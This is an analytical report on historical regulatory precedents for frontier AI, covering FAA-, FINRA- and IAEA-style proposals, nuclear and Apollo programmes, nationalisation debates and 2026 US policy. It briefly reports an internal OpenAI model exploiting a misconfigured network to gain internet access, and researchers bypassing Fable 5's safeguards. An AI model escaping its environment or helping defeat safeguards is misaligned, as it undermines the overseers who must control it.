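# Historical regulatory precedents for governing frontier AI

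## What a precedent has to match, and how frontier AI is governed now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. Governments have regulated dangerous technologies and risky industries for two centuries, but they have written few laws specifically for frontier AI. People who propose such laws tend to argue from precedent. They choose something that governments once directed, policed or left alone, such as nuclear power, banking or the early internet, and propose treating frontier AI the same way.

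In the summer of 2026, the heads of the three leading AI developers put forward written proposals, each based on a different existing institution. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an equivalent of FINRA, the body through which US stockbrokers regulate themselves under a federal agency. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). All three think outsiders should test the strongest models before public release, but they disagree about who should have the final say.

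Frontier AI only partly resembles aircraft, stockbrokers and uranium, which have little in common with one another. Which similarities matter depends on what the frontier AI industry and its products are like.

### The features of frontier AI

The industry is small enough that a regulator could know every major firm by name. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (August 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, with Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also active in the US and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. *New rules?* (Davies and Smakman, 2024) notes that private companies lead and fund the work, and that a few US technology firms control most of the computing power and data a newcomer would need.

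A frontier AI model has no single purpose. A boiler inspector knows what the boiler is for, but one AI model may draft letters, write software and find security holes in other people's software, for hundreds of millions of users. The technology also changes quickly, which makes it hard to say which models a law covers. A California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Computing gets cheaper every year, so a developer could have avoided the $100 million threshold by waiting. Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

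Some of the danger arises before a company releases a model. Lorica's *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a badly configured network and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. A rule that applies only from the day of release would not have covered this incident. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that because companies want to launch fast, there will be pressure to finish any pre-launch check quickly. She proposes having someone assess the strongest models inside each company at regular intervals, such as every quarter.

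There is no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reportedly bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5 and got it to do cybersecurity tasks that the safeguards should have prevented. The US government considered this serious enough to restrict the model with as little as ninety minutes' notice. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. There was no public standard for deciding who was right.

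Last, a trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Khawam points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, regulators cannot withdraw it the way they can ground an aeroplane.

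### Three questions to ask of any precedent

Cases this different need common terms, and three will do for most purposes.

*State direction* is how far a government sets a technology's goals, pays for it or owns it. Congress directed nuclear technology heavily through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave a federal commission ownership of all fissionable material (Vermeer, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, 2024).

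*Competition* covers who may enter a market and the terms on which firms compete. The US government changed those terms for the internet in 1995, when it stopped funding the public backbone and left backbone service to private operators.

*Oversight* is the power of someone outside a firm to obtain information about it and to make it change or stop. From 1852, for example, US inspectors had to test steamboat boilers with pressurized water. A regulator can easily have the power to obtain information without the power to make a firm change or stop, or the reverse.

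Oversight is prone to *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the firms it regulates instead of the public. The largest US meatpackers fought federal inspection until a scandal ruined public trust in their meat. They then supported the Meat Inspection Act of 1906, provided that taxpayers paid for the inspectors, who later worked closely with the companies they inspected. Smaller competitors found the rules harder to comply with.

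As Axios summarises them, the three chief executives' proposals are mostly about oversight, but they could also affect competition. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder. Critics fear regulatory capture for that reason. The example of the meatpackers suggests that they are right to scrutinise an industry that asks for inspection, though it does not follow that meat inspection was a mistake.

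### How researchers choose their cases

Vermeer, writing for the research organisation RAND, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these cases partly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI as governments had governed them, and partly because they differed from one another. Vermeer then scored each case on traits that affect how easy it is to govern.

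| Trait | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civil and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that a government can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The entries for genetic engineering describe the 1970s.

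Encryption is the unhappy case of the four. Until the 1970s only the US government had much use for it. Then academics with public research grants invented public-key cryptography, which made strong encryption practical for civilian use. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to have the grants stopped, and warned the organisers of a symposium that they might be breaking arms-export rules. After bad press and hearings in Congress, the agency began to talk openly with universities in 1979, and the two sides agreed on a limited form of security review.

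That agreement did not last. Banks, hospitals and online shops came to need strong encryption, but officials still treated it as a munition and restricted its export. In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that wider use would do more good than harm, and the government lifted most of the restrictions within a few years. By then there was some evidence that American software firms had lost business abroad because of them. Determined users had obtained strong encryption anyway, and the weak versions that companies had built for export left security holes that engineers were still finding in 2023. Vermeer concludes that AI policymakers should be wary of any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the spread of software or model weights.

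Genetic engineering went better at first. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, worried that they might create something that caused cancer, and voluntarily stopped certain experiments. Laboratories everywhere observed the pause. In 1975 about 140 people, including journalists and lawyers, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on the conditions for starting again. Four decades later the same approach failed. Scientists had publicly called for a halt to editing the genes of human embryos, but in 2018 a researcher in China announced the birth of gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known about it and had not prevented it. By then more people had a stake, more money was involved, and the dispute had moved from laboratory safety to ethics, where agreement is harder to reach.

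Vermeer builds three scenarios from the four histories. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical resources that governments can monitor, parts of the nuclear regime may suit it. If it is harmless, light rules like those for the internet will be enough. If it is dangerous and cheap, Vermeer would look to the shared norms of the geneticists and treat encryption as a warning. In December 2026 frontier AI seems to fit two of these descriptions at different stages. Training a model requires vast numbers of specialised chips, which a government can count. Once the weights are public, the model behaves much more like encryption. Vermeer also judged in 2024 that accounts of catastrophe from AI were too vague to support the kind of consensus that nuclear weapons produced. That judgement is out of date for cyberattacks, at least, since all three chief executives now cite them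 as an imminent threat and the US government has acted on it.

A team at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wanted a less haphazard way of choosing. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, objected that researchers had mostly picked cases by intuition, and searched US federal agencies systematically instead. They took from earlier literature six traits that an AI regulator would seem to need, and found a number to stand for each:

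- For strictness, they counted the terms in each agency's regulations that impose a restriction.
- For expertise, they took the share of staff with a doctorate.
- For willingness to confront powerful companies, they collected each agency's thousand largest fines since 2000 and kept those that fell on current members of the S&P 500, the index of large US companies.
- For attention to risk and to uncertainty, which they treated as separate traits, they counted the relevant terms in the regulations.
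- For attention to rare catastrophes they tried the same, got no valid results, and dropped the trait.

They combined the five remaining measures into one ranking and checked their approach with five expert interviews. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ranked first, scoring 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Federal Reserve, which supervises banks, came second at 0.54, and the average was 0.03. Several other financial regulators, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, also ranked near the top. The FAA's office for commercial space launches and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both reached the 98th percentile, and the FAA as a whole reached the 96th. So Amodei's model did well, but none of the three executives had named the EPA. FINRA and the IAEA could not appear in the ranking because neither is a US federal agency.

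The ranking favors agencies with long rulebooks, whether or not their rules work. The Federal Communications Commission reached the 96th percentile, although the team saw nothing relevant to AI in its individual regulations. Anderson-Samways and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and offer the agencies as candidates for closer study, without endorsing any of them. The loss of the sixth trait is a more serious problem because the search cannot show which agencies best handle rare catastrophes, which are much of the reason for treating frontier AI differently from other software.

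The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied fewer cases in more depth. Davies and Smakman drew on expert studies of three UK regimes, covering medicines, financial services, and carbon emissions under the Climate Change Act 2008. The experts asked the same questions about each: what the regulation is for, what mechanisms it uses, how it produces public benefit, who bears liability and the cost of compliance, and how limits on access affect research and market size. Davies and Smakman acknowledge that none of the three neatly matches AI.

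Some of their findings bear on the current proposals. In their view, voluntary and industry-led schemes were no substitute for a public regulator with strong enforcement powers, which is a problem for proposals to start with a voluntary body. Regulators that had to promote innovation or competitiveness alongside safety risked doing worse on safety, with little public benefit in return. Monitoring products after they went on sale also mattered, and some sectors had done it badly because they lacked resources. The finance and climate regimes also deal with harm that builds up across a sector, which testing a single product would not detect.

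### How analogies go wrong

People can easily choose a precedent for the conclusion it supports. Those who want strict rules early can cite steamboats. In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed an inspection law that summer but didn't define a safe boiler. Boats kept exploding, and Congress didn't create a central inspection service until 1871. Opponents of strict early rules can cite Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle and limited the vehicle to four miles an hour, or two in towns. Parliament kept strict limits until 1896, and commentators have blamed them ever since for Britain's loss of its early lead in motoring. Neither case establishes whether AI is more like a steamboat or a motor car.

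Careful studies can have a mild form of the same problem. Vermeer and the Ada Lovelace team both started from comparisons already in circulation, so they were unlikely to include a case that nobody had invoked before. The federal search avoids this, but it measures agencies by their vocabulary.

The opposite mistake is to choose a good case but copy the institution without the conditions that made it work. The Asilomar pause held because the researchers were few, shared an understanding of the risk and had a narrow technical question to settle. Those conditions were missing in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a call for a pause in AI development. Vermeer notes that developers ignored it, as did many of its signatories. The conditions a law was written for can also change. The drafters of the Locomotive Act had steam engines of twelve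 to fourteen tons in mind, but thirty years later the same rules applied to cars that weighed about one ton.

### The US position in December 2026

The US government borrowed a tool of this kind this year. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes how President Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025 by revoking the previous administration's AI order, which included a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of developers' own safety tests. The policy began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities.

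On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, the director of the NSA decides, with the help of a classified benchmark, which models are capable enough at cyberattack to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. Taking part is voluntary, and a clause rules out reading the section as authorising compulsory licensing or approval. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order nevertheless creates the government measure that a compulsory system would need to determine when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The measure covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was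 dangerous in biology but unremarkable at hacking would fall outside it.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau used a much older power. It ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national, including those on its own staff, from Fable 5, its most advanced public model, and Mythos 5, the restricted counterpart. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 stayed down for nineteen days. To get the order lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 came back only for approved US organisations.

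This oversight was lopsided. The government could stop the models, but it acted on a warning from Amazon to the Treasury Secretary, even though the Commerce Department already had an agreement with Anthropic to test models before release. The Atlantic Council traces much of the trouble to the use of export controls, which normally target a defined end use, such as building a weapon. Here officials used them to take a working commercial service away from a whole class of people, without publishing criteria or explaining the decision publicly. The Council proposes requiring a written finding of broad, continuing harm before any such order, notice to Congress within 48 hours, and expiry after 30 days unless new evidence justifies renewal.

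Other developers adjusted at once. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release, and in July the administration cleared a general launch. The same month CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials had begun choosing which organisations could have early access to new models, which developers had previously decided themselves.

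The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, concludes that these steps amount to licensing, because the government now influences what standards a model must meet, who sees it first and when the public gets it. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the right, reached much the same view in June. A White House official has denied that the government approves releases. The order's text supports the denial, but a developer that watched what happened to Anthropic has good reason to treat a request as a requirement. The arrangement also lacks the protections that licensing gives applicants. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August without publishing it, and in mid-October outsiders still did not know which models it covered, as Conner explains in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’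 in the Chokepoint State*, sees the June order as an attempt to govern by executive discretion and bypass ordinary rule-making.

Congress could supply the missing rules but has not yet done so. The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. It followed an earlier, broader draft that FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives its purpose as federal oversight of the "development and deployment" of frontier AI, so it would cover companies' internal work before they release a model. The largest developers would have to publish their safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new office in the Commerce Department. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill went to committee on July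 23. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven other or related AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 4, 2026) describes it as the least prescriptive of three serious proposals. It would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. The other two are the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside the companies. The White House has given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors under a voluntary accord. Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. New York, California and Illinois have, and none of the three federal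 bills would override stronger state rules.

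## The Manhattan Project and Apollo: the state sets the goal and pays

Under all three federal bills, private companies would still decide what to build and pay for it themselves. Some people would rather have the government do both, and they usually cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or Apollo, which put astronauts on the Moon. In each case the US government set a single goal, paid for the work and was the only customer. But the army ran the Manhattan Project in secret, while a civilian agency ran Apollo in public.

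### The army builds a bomb

Starting in 1939, scientists warned that Germany might be developing an atomic weapon, and in January 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt secretly gave tentative approval for the US to build an atomic bomb. The Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District to do the work, and General Leslie Groves took command that September. Nobody knew which way of making the explosive material would work on a large scale, so the Army paid for two at once. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. Its scientists tested one in July 1945, and the US dropped two on Japan in August.

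Private organisations did most of the work under army command. The University of California ran Los Alamos, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran plants at Oak Ridge, and the chemical company DuPont designed, built and ran Hanford. Critics had accused DuPont of profiteering from the First World War, so it took only its costs and a fee of one dollar. At its peak in 1944 the project employed about 130,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were helping to make. There was hardly any competition, since Groves chose the firms and none could sell the product to anyone else.

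The first cost estimate for the Manhattan Project, covering 1942 to 1944, was about $148 million. By 1946 the project had cost $2.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009). Congress had little chance to object. Secretary of War Henry Stimson discouraged members from asking questions or visiting the sites, and in February 1944 congressional leaders approved what amounted to a "blank check" while knowing almost nothing about the project. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war contracts, dropped an inquiry into Hanford at Stimson's request. Truman got a full briefing only in April 1945, after becoming president.

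With so little oversight, nobody outside the project could reconsider its goal. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the original reason for the bomb, but work continued. In June a group of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory urged the government to demonstrate the weapon to other countries before using it on Japan, but they had no power to delay anything.

The Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Congress more effectively than from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos whom British security had cleared, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet engineers tested a close copy in 1949. Proposals for the state to take over frontier AI to prevent theft need to account for this security failure.

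### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

After the war, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which created a commission of five civilians. The commission took over the army's plants, laboratories and staff at the start of 1947. It owned all fissile material, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the facilities that could produce it. Inventors could not patent anything useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons.

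The Act extended the monopoly to information. Anything about designing weapons, producing fissile material or using it to generate power was "restricted data" from the moment anyone thought of it, inside government or out, until the commission released it. Anyone who passed it on intending to harm the US could face the death penalty. Oversight was better than during the war, because the commission had to keep a new joint committee of Congress informed about its work.

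An opinion article in *The Hill*, which OODA Loop summarises, presents the commission as a warning against nationalising AI, because the commission put weapons ahead of civilian electricity. That complaint is fair, and in 1954 Congress changed the law to let companies own reactors. But the article goes too far in suggesting that a different policy might have made electricity almost free, since reactors are expensive to build whoever owns them.

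The Act would be hard to copy for AI. The commission's monopoly rested on materials that took enormous plants to make. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that a weapon also needs a missile or an aircraft to carry it, and that export controls restrict these. Published model weights have no such bottleneck. A government could own the largest computing clusters, as the commission owned Oak Ridge, but owning the knowledge would be much harder. In 1946 most of the engineering detail was still secret and the people who knew it had been working for the government, whereas AI researchers have published much of the engineering detail in their field.

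### A civilian agency with a deadline

The Soviet Union put the first person into space in April 1961. The next month President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home safely before the end of the decade. The job went to NASA, a civilian agency that Congress had created in 1958. NASA had to ask for its money in public every year, and the public could see on television whether it had met the deadline. It met the deadline with Apollo 11 in July 1969.

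Companies built nearly all the hardware. Between 80% and 90% of NASA's spending went on contracts, and in the mid-1960s about nine in ten of the roughly 400,000 people on its programmes worked for companies or universities. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built a stage of the Saturn V rocket, which accounted for $6.4 billion of Apollo's $19.4 billion. Grumman built the lunar lander. Firms competed for contracts but took little financial risk once they had won them, because NASA generally paid their costs plus a fee. Decades later, it began to buy some launches at fixed prices. NASA kept enough engineers of its own to understand what the contractors were doing, and it posted staff in their factories.

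That arrangement failed on 27 January 1967, when a fire during a launch-pad rehearsal killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. NASA had filled the cabin, which contained a lot of flammable material, with pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure. The hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not pull it open against the pressure. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because there was no fuel in the rocket.

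NASA's administrator, James Webb, persuaded President Lyndon Johnson to let the agency investigate itself. The director of a NASA research centre led the board, and most of the other members also worked for NASA. Their report still harshly criticised both NASA and North American Aviation for poor design, workmanship and quality control. The drawback of self-investigation was clearer in what NASA withheld from Congress. More than a year before the fire, a NASA review had found serious problems at North American, and Senator Walter Mondale revealed that review. NASA redesigned the cabin and did not launch a crew until October 1968. Congress also created a permanent panel to advise the agency on safety.

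NASA had the access and technical knowledge that most regulators lack, but it also had a deadline to meet. A government that built its own frontier models would have the same conflict of interest. If it had first taken over every developer, no competitor would be left with the expertise to notice its mistakes.

### Who has the money now

Stine compares the two programmes with federal energy research after the 1973 oil embargo. Observers have generally judged that research less successful. The first two columns of figures are in 2008 dollars.

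| Programme | Total cost | Average per year | Share of federal spending in peak year | Share of GDP in peak year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) estimates that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost 0.4% of GDP a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. But 0.4% was the share in the most expensive year, so $100 billion is closer to a ceiling than an average.

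Private companies already spend far more than that. US GDP in 2025 was a little under $31 trillion, so 0.4% of it is about $120 billion. That year Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $400 billion, or about 1.3% of GDP, on buildings and equipment, mostly data centres and the chips inside them. This was more than three times the peak share of either programme, and all four companies planned to spend more in 2026. The comparison is rough, because some of the money went abroad and some went on warehouses and other ordinary property. But even if only half had gone on American data centres, the share would still have been above 0.6%.

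In the 1960s the federal government was the dominant funder of research and development, and its spending reached almost 2% of GDP in 1964, according to the Congressional Budget Office. An agency that pays for everything can choose the goal, inspect the accounts and cancel the work. A public AI programme on the scale of Apollo would be a minority investor in a field that others had already funded, and it would have to bid against them for chips, electricity and staff. It could buy access to models or pay for research that companies neglect. Money alone let the government decide what was built in 1942 and 1961, but to decide what the leading AI developers build, it would need to buy them or use its legal powers over them.

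### The Genesis Mission

The current US programme illustrates the change. President Trump's order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It put the Department of Energy in charge, which traces its origins and its laboratories to that project. In the department's announcement, Secretary Chris Wright also cited Apollo.

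The order was more modest than the comparison suggests. The department had to combine its supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models into one platform for researchers. It had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The work depended on whatever money Congress provided. Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* noted that the order set no budget and came after federal agencies had made massive cuts to research grants.

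A year later, about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis science programme, and companies another $2.5 billion, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. In one, Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed simulation of its experimental fusion device to improve how the real one runs. Another, under the physics laboratory Fermilab, will use AI to design microchips that can survive radiation and extreme cold.

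DuPont worked for the government at cost, whereas under Genesis, AI companies help to pay for the government's programme. Eleven of them committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October 2026, including $1 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, $500 million from its rival AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). The companies gain research customers and the government's scientists gain tools, but the order gives the government no say over which models the companies train.

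Congress has been reluctant to fund Genesis. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft in November would cap Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $468 million. That is less than half of one percent of the $100 billion that Chessen and Martell had in mind. Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, told Wilkinson that funding limits its impact. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil has also had to rebut reports that the department is diverting money to Genesis from other research. Groves never had to account for money in this way. This scrutiny is a good sign for oversight, but it also shows how far Genesis is from being a second Manhattan Project.

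### Proposals to go further

In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a project closer to the original Manhattan Project, in which the US national security establishment would take charge of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. By late 2026, 2027 or 2028, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster would go up at record speed. Aschenbrenner argued that AGI would decide military competition with China and that start-ups could not keep its secrets. The earliest of those dates has arrived without a takeover, but the forecast runs to 2028.

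In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It wanted long-term federal contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Despite the program's name, the companies would have remained privately owned.

Other proposals would change who owns the AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the government should own half of each large one. Officials in the Trump administration have held preliminary talks with developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about taking shares or a portion of profits. The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take the companies over completely. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he argues that a few untrustworthy executives control a technology that some of their own researchers think could kill everyone,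 and that the public cannot see what happens inside their laboratories. Many readers took this for a proposal to bail out the industry. Ackerman replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should receive nothing, and proposed using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilisation, to take the companies.

US law makes that very difficult. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. The Defense Production Act lets officials put the government's orders ahead of other customers' but gives them no general power to seize a company. When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not do so without authority from Congress. Ackerman's complaint about secrecy is stronger than the proposed remedy, because Congress could give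 inspectors access to the laboratories without the government owning them.

Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes every version, including partial stakes. Thierer mainly argues that officials, rather than competition, would determine which firms and methods get support, and that companies would then put their effort into pleasing politicians. Thierer cites the government's special share in U.S. Steel, which the administration used to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Another example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares. It protected existing airlines so consistently that the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Jimmy Carter had appointed to reform it, concluded that abolishing it was the only solution. Thierer also worries that, as people increasingly get information from AI models, a government with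 a stake in the developers could pressure them to favour its own views.

The point about speech has no counterpart in the histories of the bomb or the Moon landing, and it counts heavily against state ownership of a product that hundreds of millions of people consult. The argument from competition is weaker, because Thierer imagines thousands of entrepreneurs while three companies lead the field. The airline board also regulated an existing consumer market, so its record is weak evidence of whether a government can build something new. The US government showed in 1945 and 1969 that it could, when it had a precise goal and did not have to please customers.

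Thierer fears for the market, whereas Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, questions the nuclear comparison itself. Gibbons thinks analysts have neglected how the comparison applies to command and control, safety and the Manhattan Project. Command is similar in both fields, since a US president alone can order a nuclear launch and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions. Gibbons finds the analogy useful as a warning about leaving so much to one person. But a launch kills people within half an hour, while a released model does its damage later, when malicious users apply it at scale. Nothing in the nuclear field resembles giving the general public a powerful capability. Gibbons's example also raises a difficulty for nationalisation, because if an executive agency took ownership, the decision to release a model could simply pass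 from one chief executive to one president.

In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects to the comfort that such comparisons bring. He observes that people who invoke the nuclear arms race know that governments managed it and that the West won the Cold War, so the analogy implies a good outcome that nobody has to defend. The Manhattan Project offers similar reassurance, since its first bomb test succeeded.

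### One product against many

Stine attributes much of the difference between energy research and the Manhattan Project and Apollo to their goals. Fear of a German bomb led to the goal of building a bomb, and Soviet success in space led to the goal of a Moon landing. Expensive and insecure oil led to several goals that sometimes conflicted, including commercial success, a wider range of fuels and a cleaner environment. The customers also differed, because the government meant to use the bomb and the Moon rocket itself, while energy technology had to appeal to private buyers. In 1980 Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support projects that were too risky for industry. It was gone by 1986, after oil prices fell and the Reagan administration withdrew its support.

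Frontier AI has more in common with energy on both counts. Its users, most of them outside government, want thousands of different things from it. Genesis aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade, but it is hard to measure that productivity and even harder to decide when the work is finished.

Chessen and Martell prefer Apollo to the Manhattan Project for this reason. They describe the bomb as a single-use product and Apollo as a public effort involving the whole of society, with both civilian and military uses. They are right about Apollo's openness, and they make a good case that secret, military development of AGI would feed public distrust, concentrate power and provoke China. But Apollo had spin-offs because NASA had one very specific goal. Chessen and Martell's own programme has seven aims, ranging from safety research and better public data to new power stations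 and diplomacy with China. It has no single goal equivalent to the Moon landing, and by Stine's criteria it looks more like energy research than Apollo.

The method would suit a narrower goal, such as building a data centre from which a foreign intelligence service cannot steal model weights. The government could hire skilled attackers to test it. The strongest reply to critics of a state project also concerns theft. One objection to *Situational Awareness* was that electricity and jet engines matter to the military too, yet the government never needed to nationalise them because it could keep the last few steps of making a weapon secret. A reader of *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* answered that those industries have no single choke point, whereas most of the difficulty of making an AGI would go into weights that a thief could copy. That is a good argument for the state to guard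 the weights, but it does not show that the state should decide how to train them.

### Taking over the experts

In 1942 most American nuclear physicists worked in universities, hardly any companies wanted to hire them, and the war gave them a powerful reason to join the Manhattan Project. NASA began with about 8,000 staff from an older aeronautics agency and soon acquired the army's rocket engineers. Expertise in frontier AI, by contrast, "remains concentrated in a handful of companies" while the government tries to catch up, according to the think tank CNAS (2025). Nearly all the leading research teams trace their origins to Google DeepMind or OpenAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025).

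A takeover would give the government the buildings, chips and weights at once, but the researchers would have to agree to stay, and many could afford to leave. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts about a state-run project, and they were sceptical for much the same reason. They did think that the companies' defences against spies were seriously weak and that the government had a role in strengthening them. The Washington Examiner article proposes a partnership modelled on Operation Warp Speed, which in 2020 paid private companies to develop Covid vaccines and coordinated their work.

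*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in the Cairo Review in June 2026, also argues that outright seizure is unlikely without a major crisis. A takeover would raise disputes over compensation, liability and intellectual property that courts could not resolve quickly. The article predicts that the companies will stay privately owned while the government gains influence through contracts and emergency powers, as it has with arms manufacturers.

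Even China has not nationalised its leading AI developers. The Cairo Review finds a mixture of private companies and what it calls "state steering", although American commentators sometimes describe Chinese AI as a state project. Officials register models, build computing centres, buy services and set standards, and they can give a company instructions without owning it. They have more power to compel cooperation than their American counterparts, but they have good reason to use it carefully, because a state laboratory with all the chips it wanted might still fall behind if its best researchers left.

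## Defence contracting: private firms with one main customer

Since the 1950s, the US government has directed the country's arms industry without owning it. Private companies build nearly all American warships, missiles and combat aircraft, but officials decide what they build, who may work on it and which countries may buy it. People who want the government to direct frontier AI without taking over the developers can cite this arrangement as a precedent. It has produced some of the world's most capable weapons, but often late and over budget.

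Before the Second World War, the army and navy relied heavily on government-owned arsenals and shipyards. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025) traces how Congress and successive presidents shifted production to private companies. In 1967, for example, Congress required the navy to have all its new ships built in private yards.

### Control through the contract

A weapons programme starts with a specification. Officials set out, for example, how far an aircraft must fly, what it must carry and often how the manufacturer must test each part. They can refuse delivery of anything that falls short. Changing the specification halfway is expensive. *Strengthening the United States’ Defense Industrial Base*, a 2026 White House assessment of the arms industry, gives the example of the Constellation frigate. In 2025 the navy cancelled every ship that the builder had not started, because an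 unstable design had delayed the first by three years.

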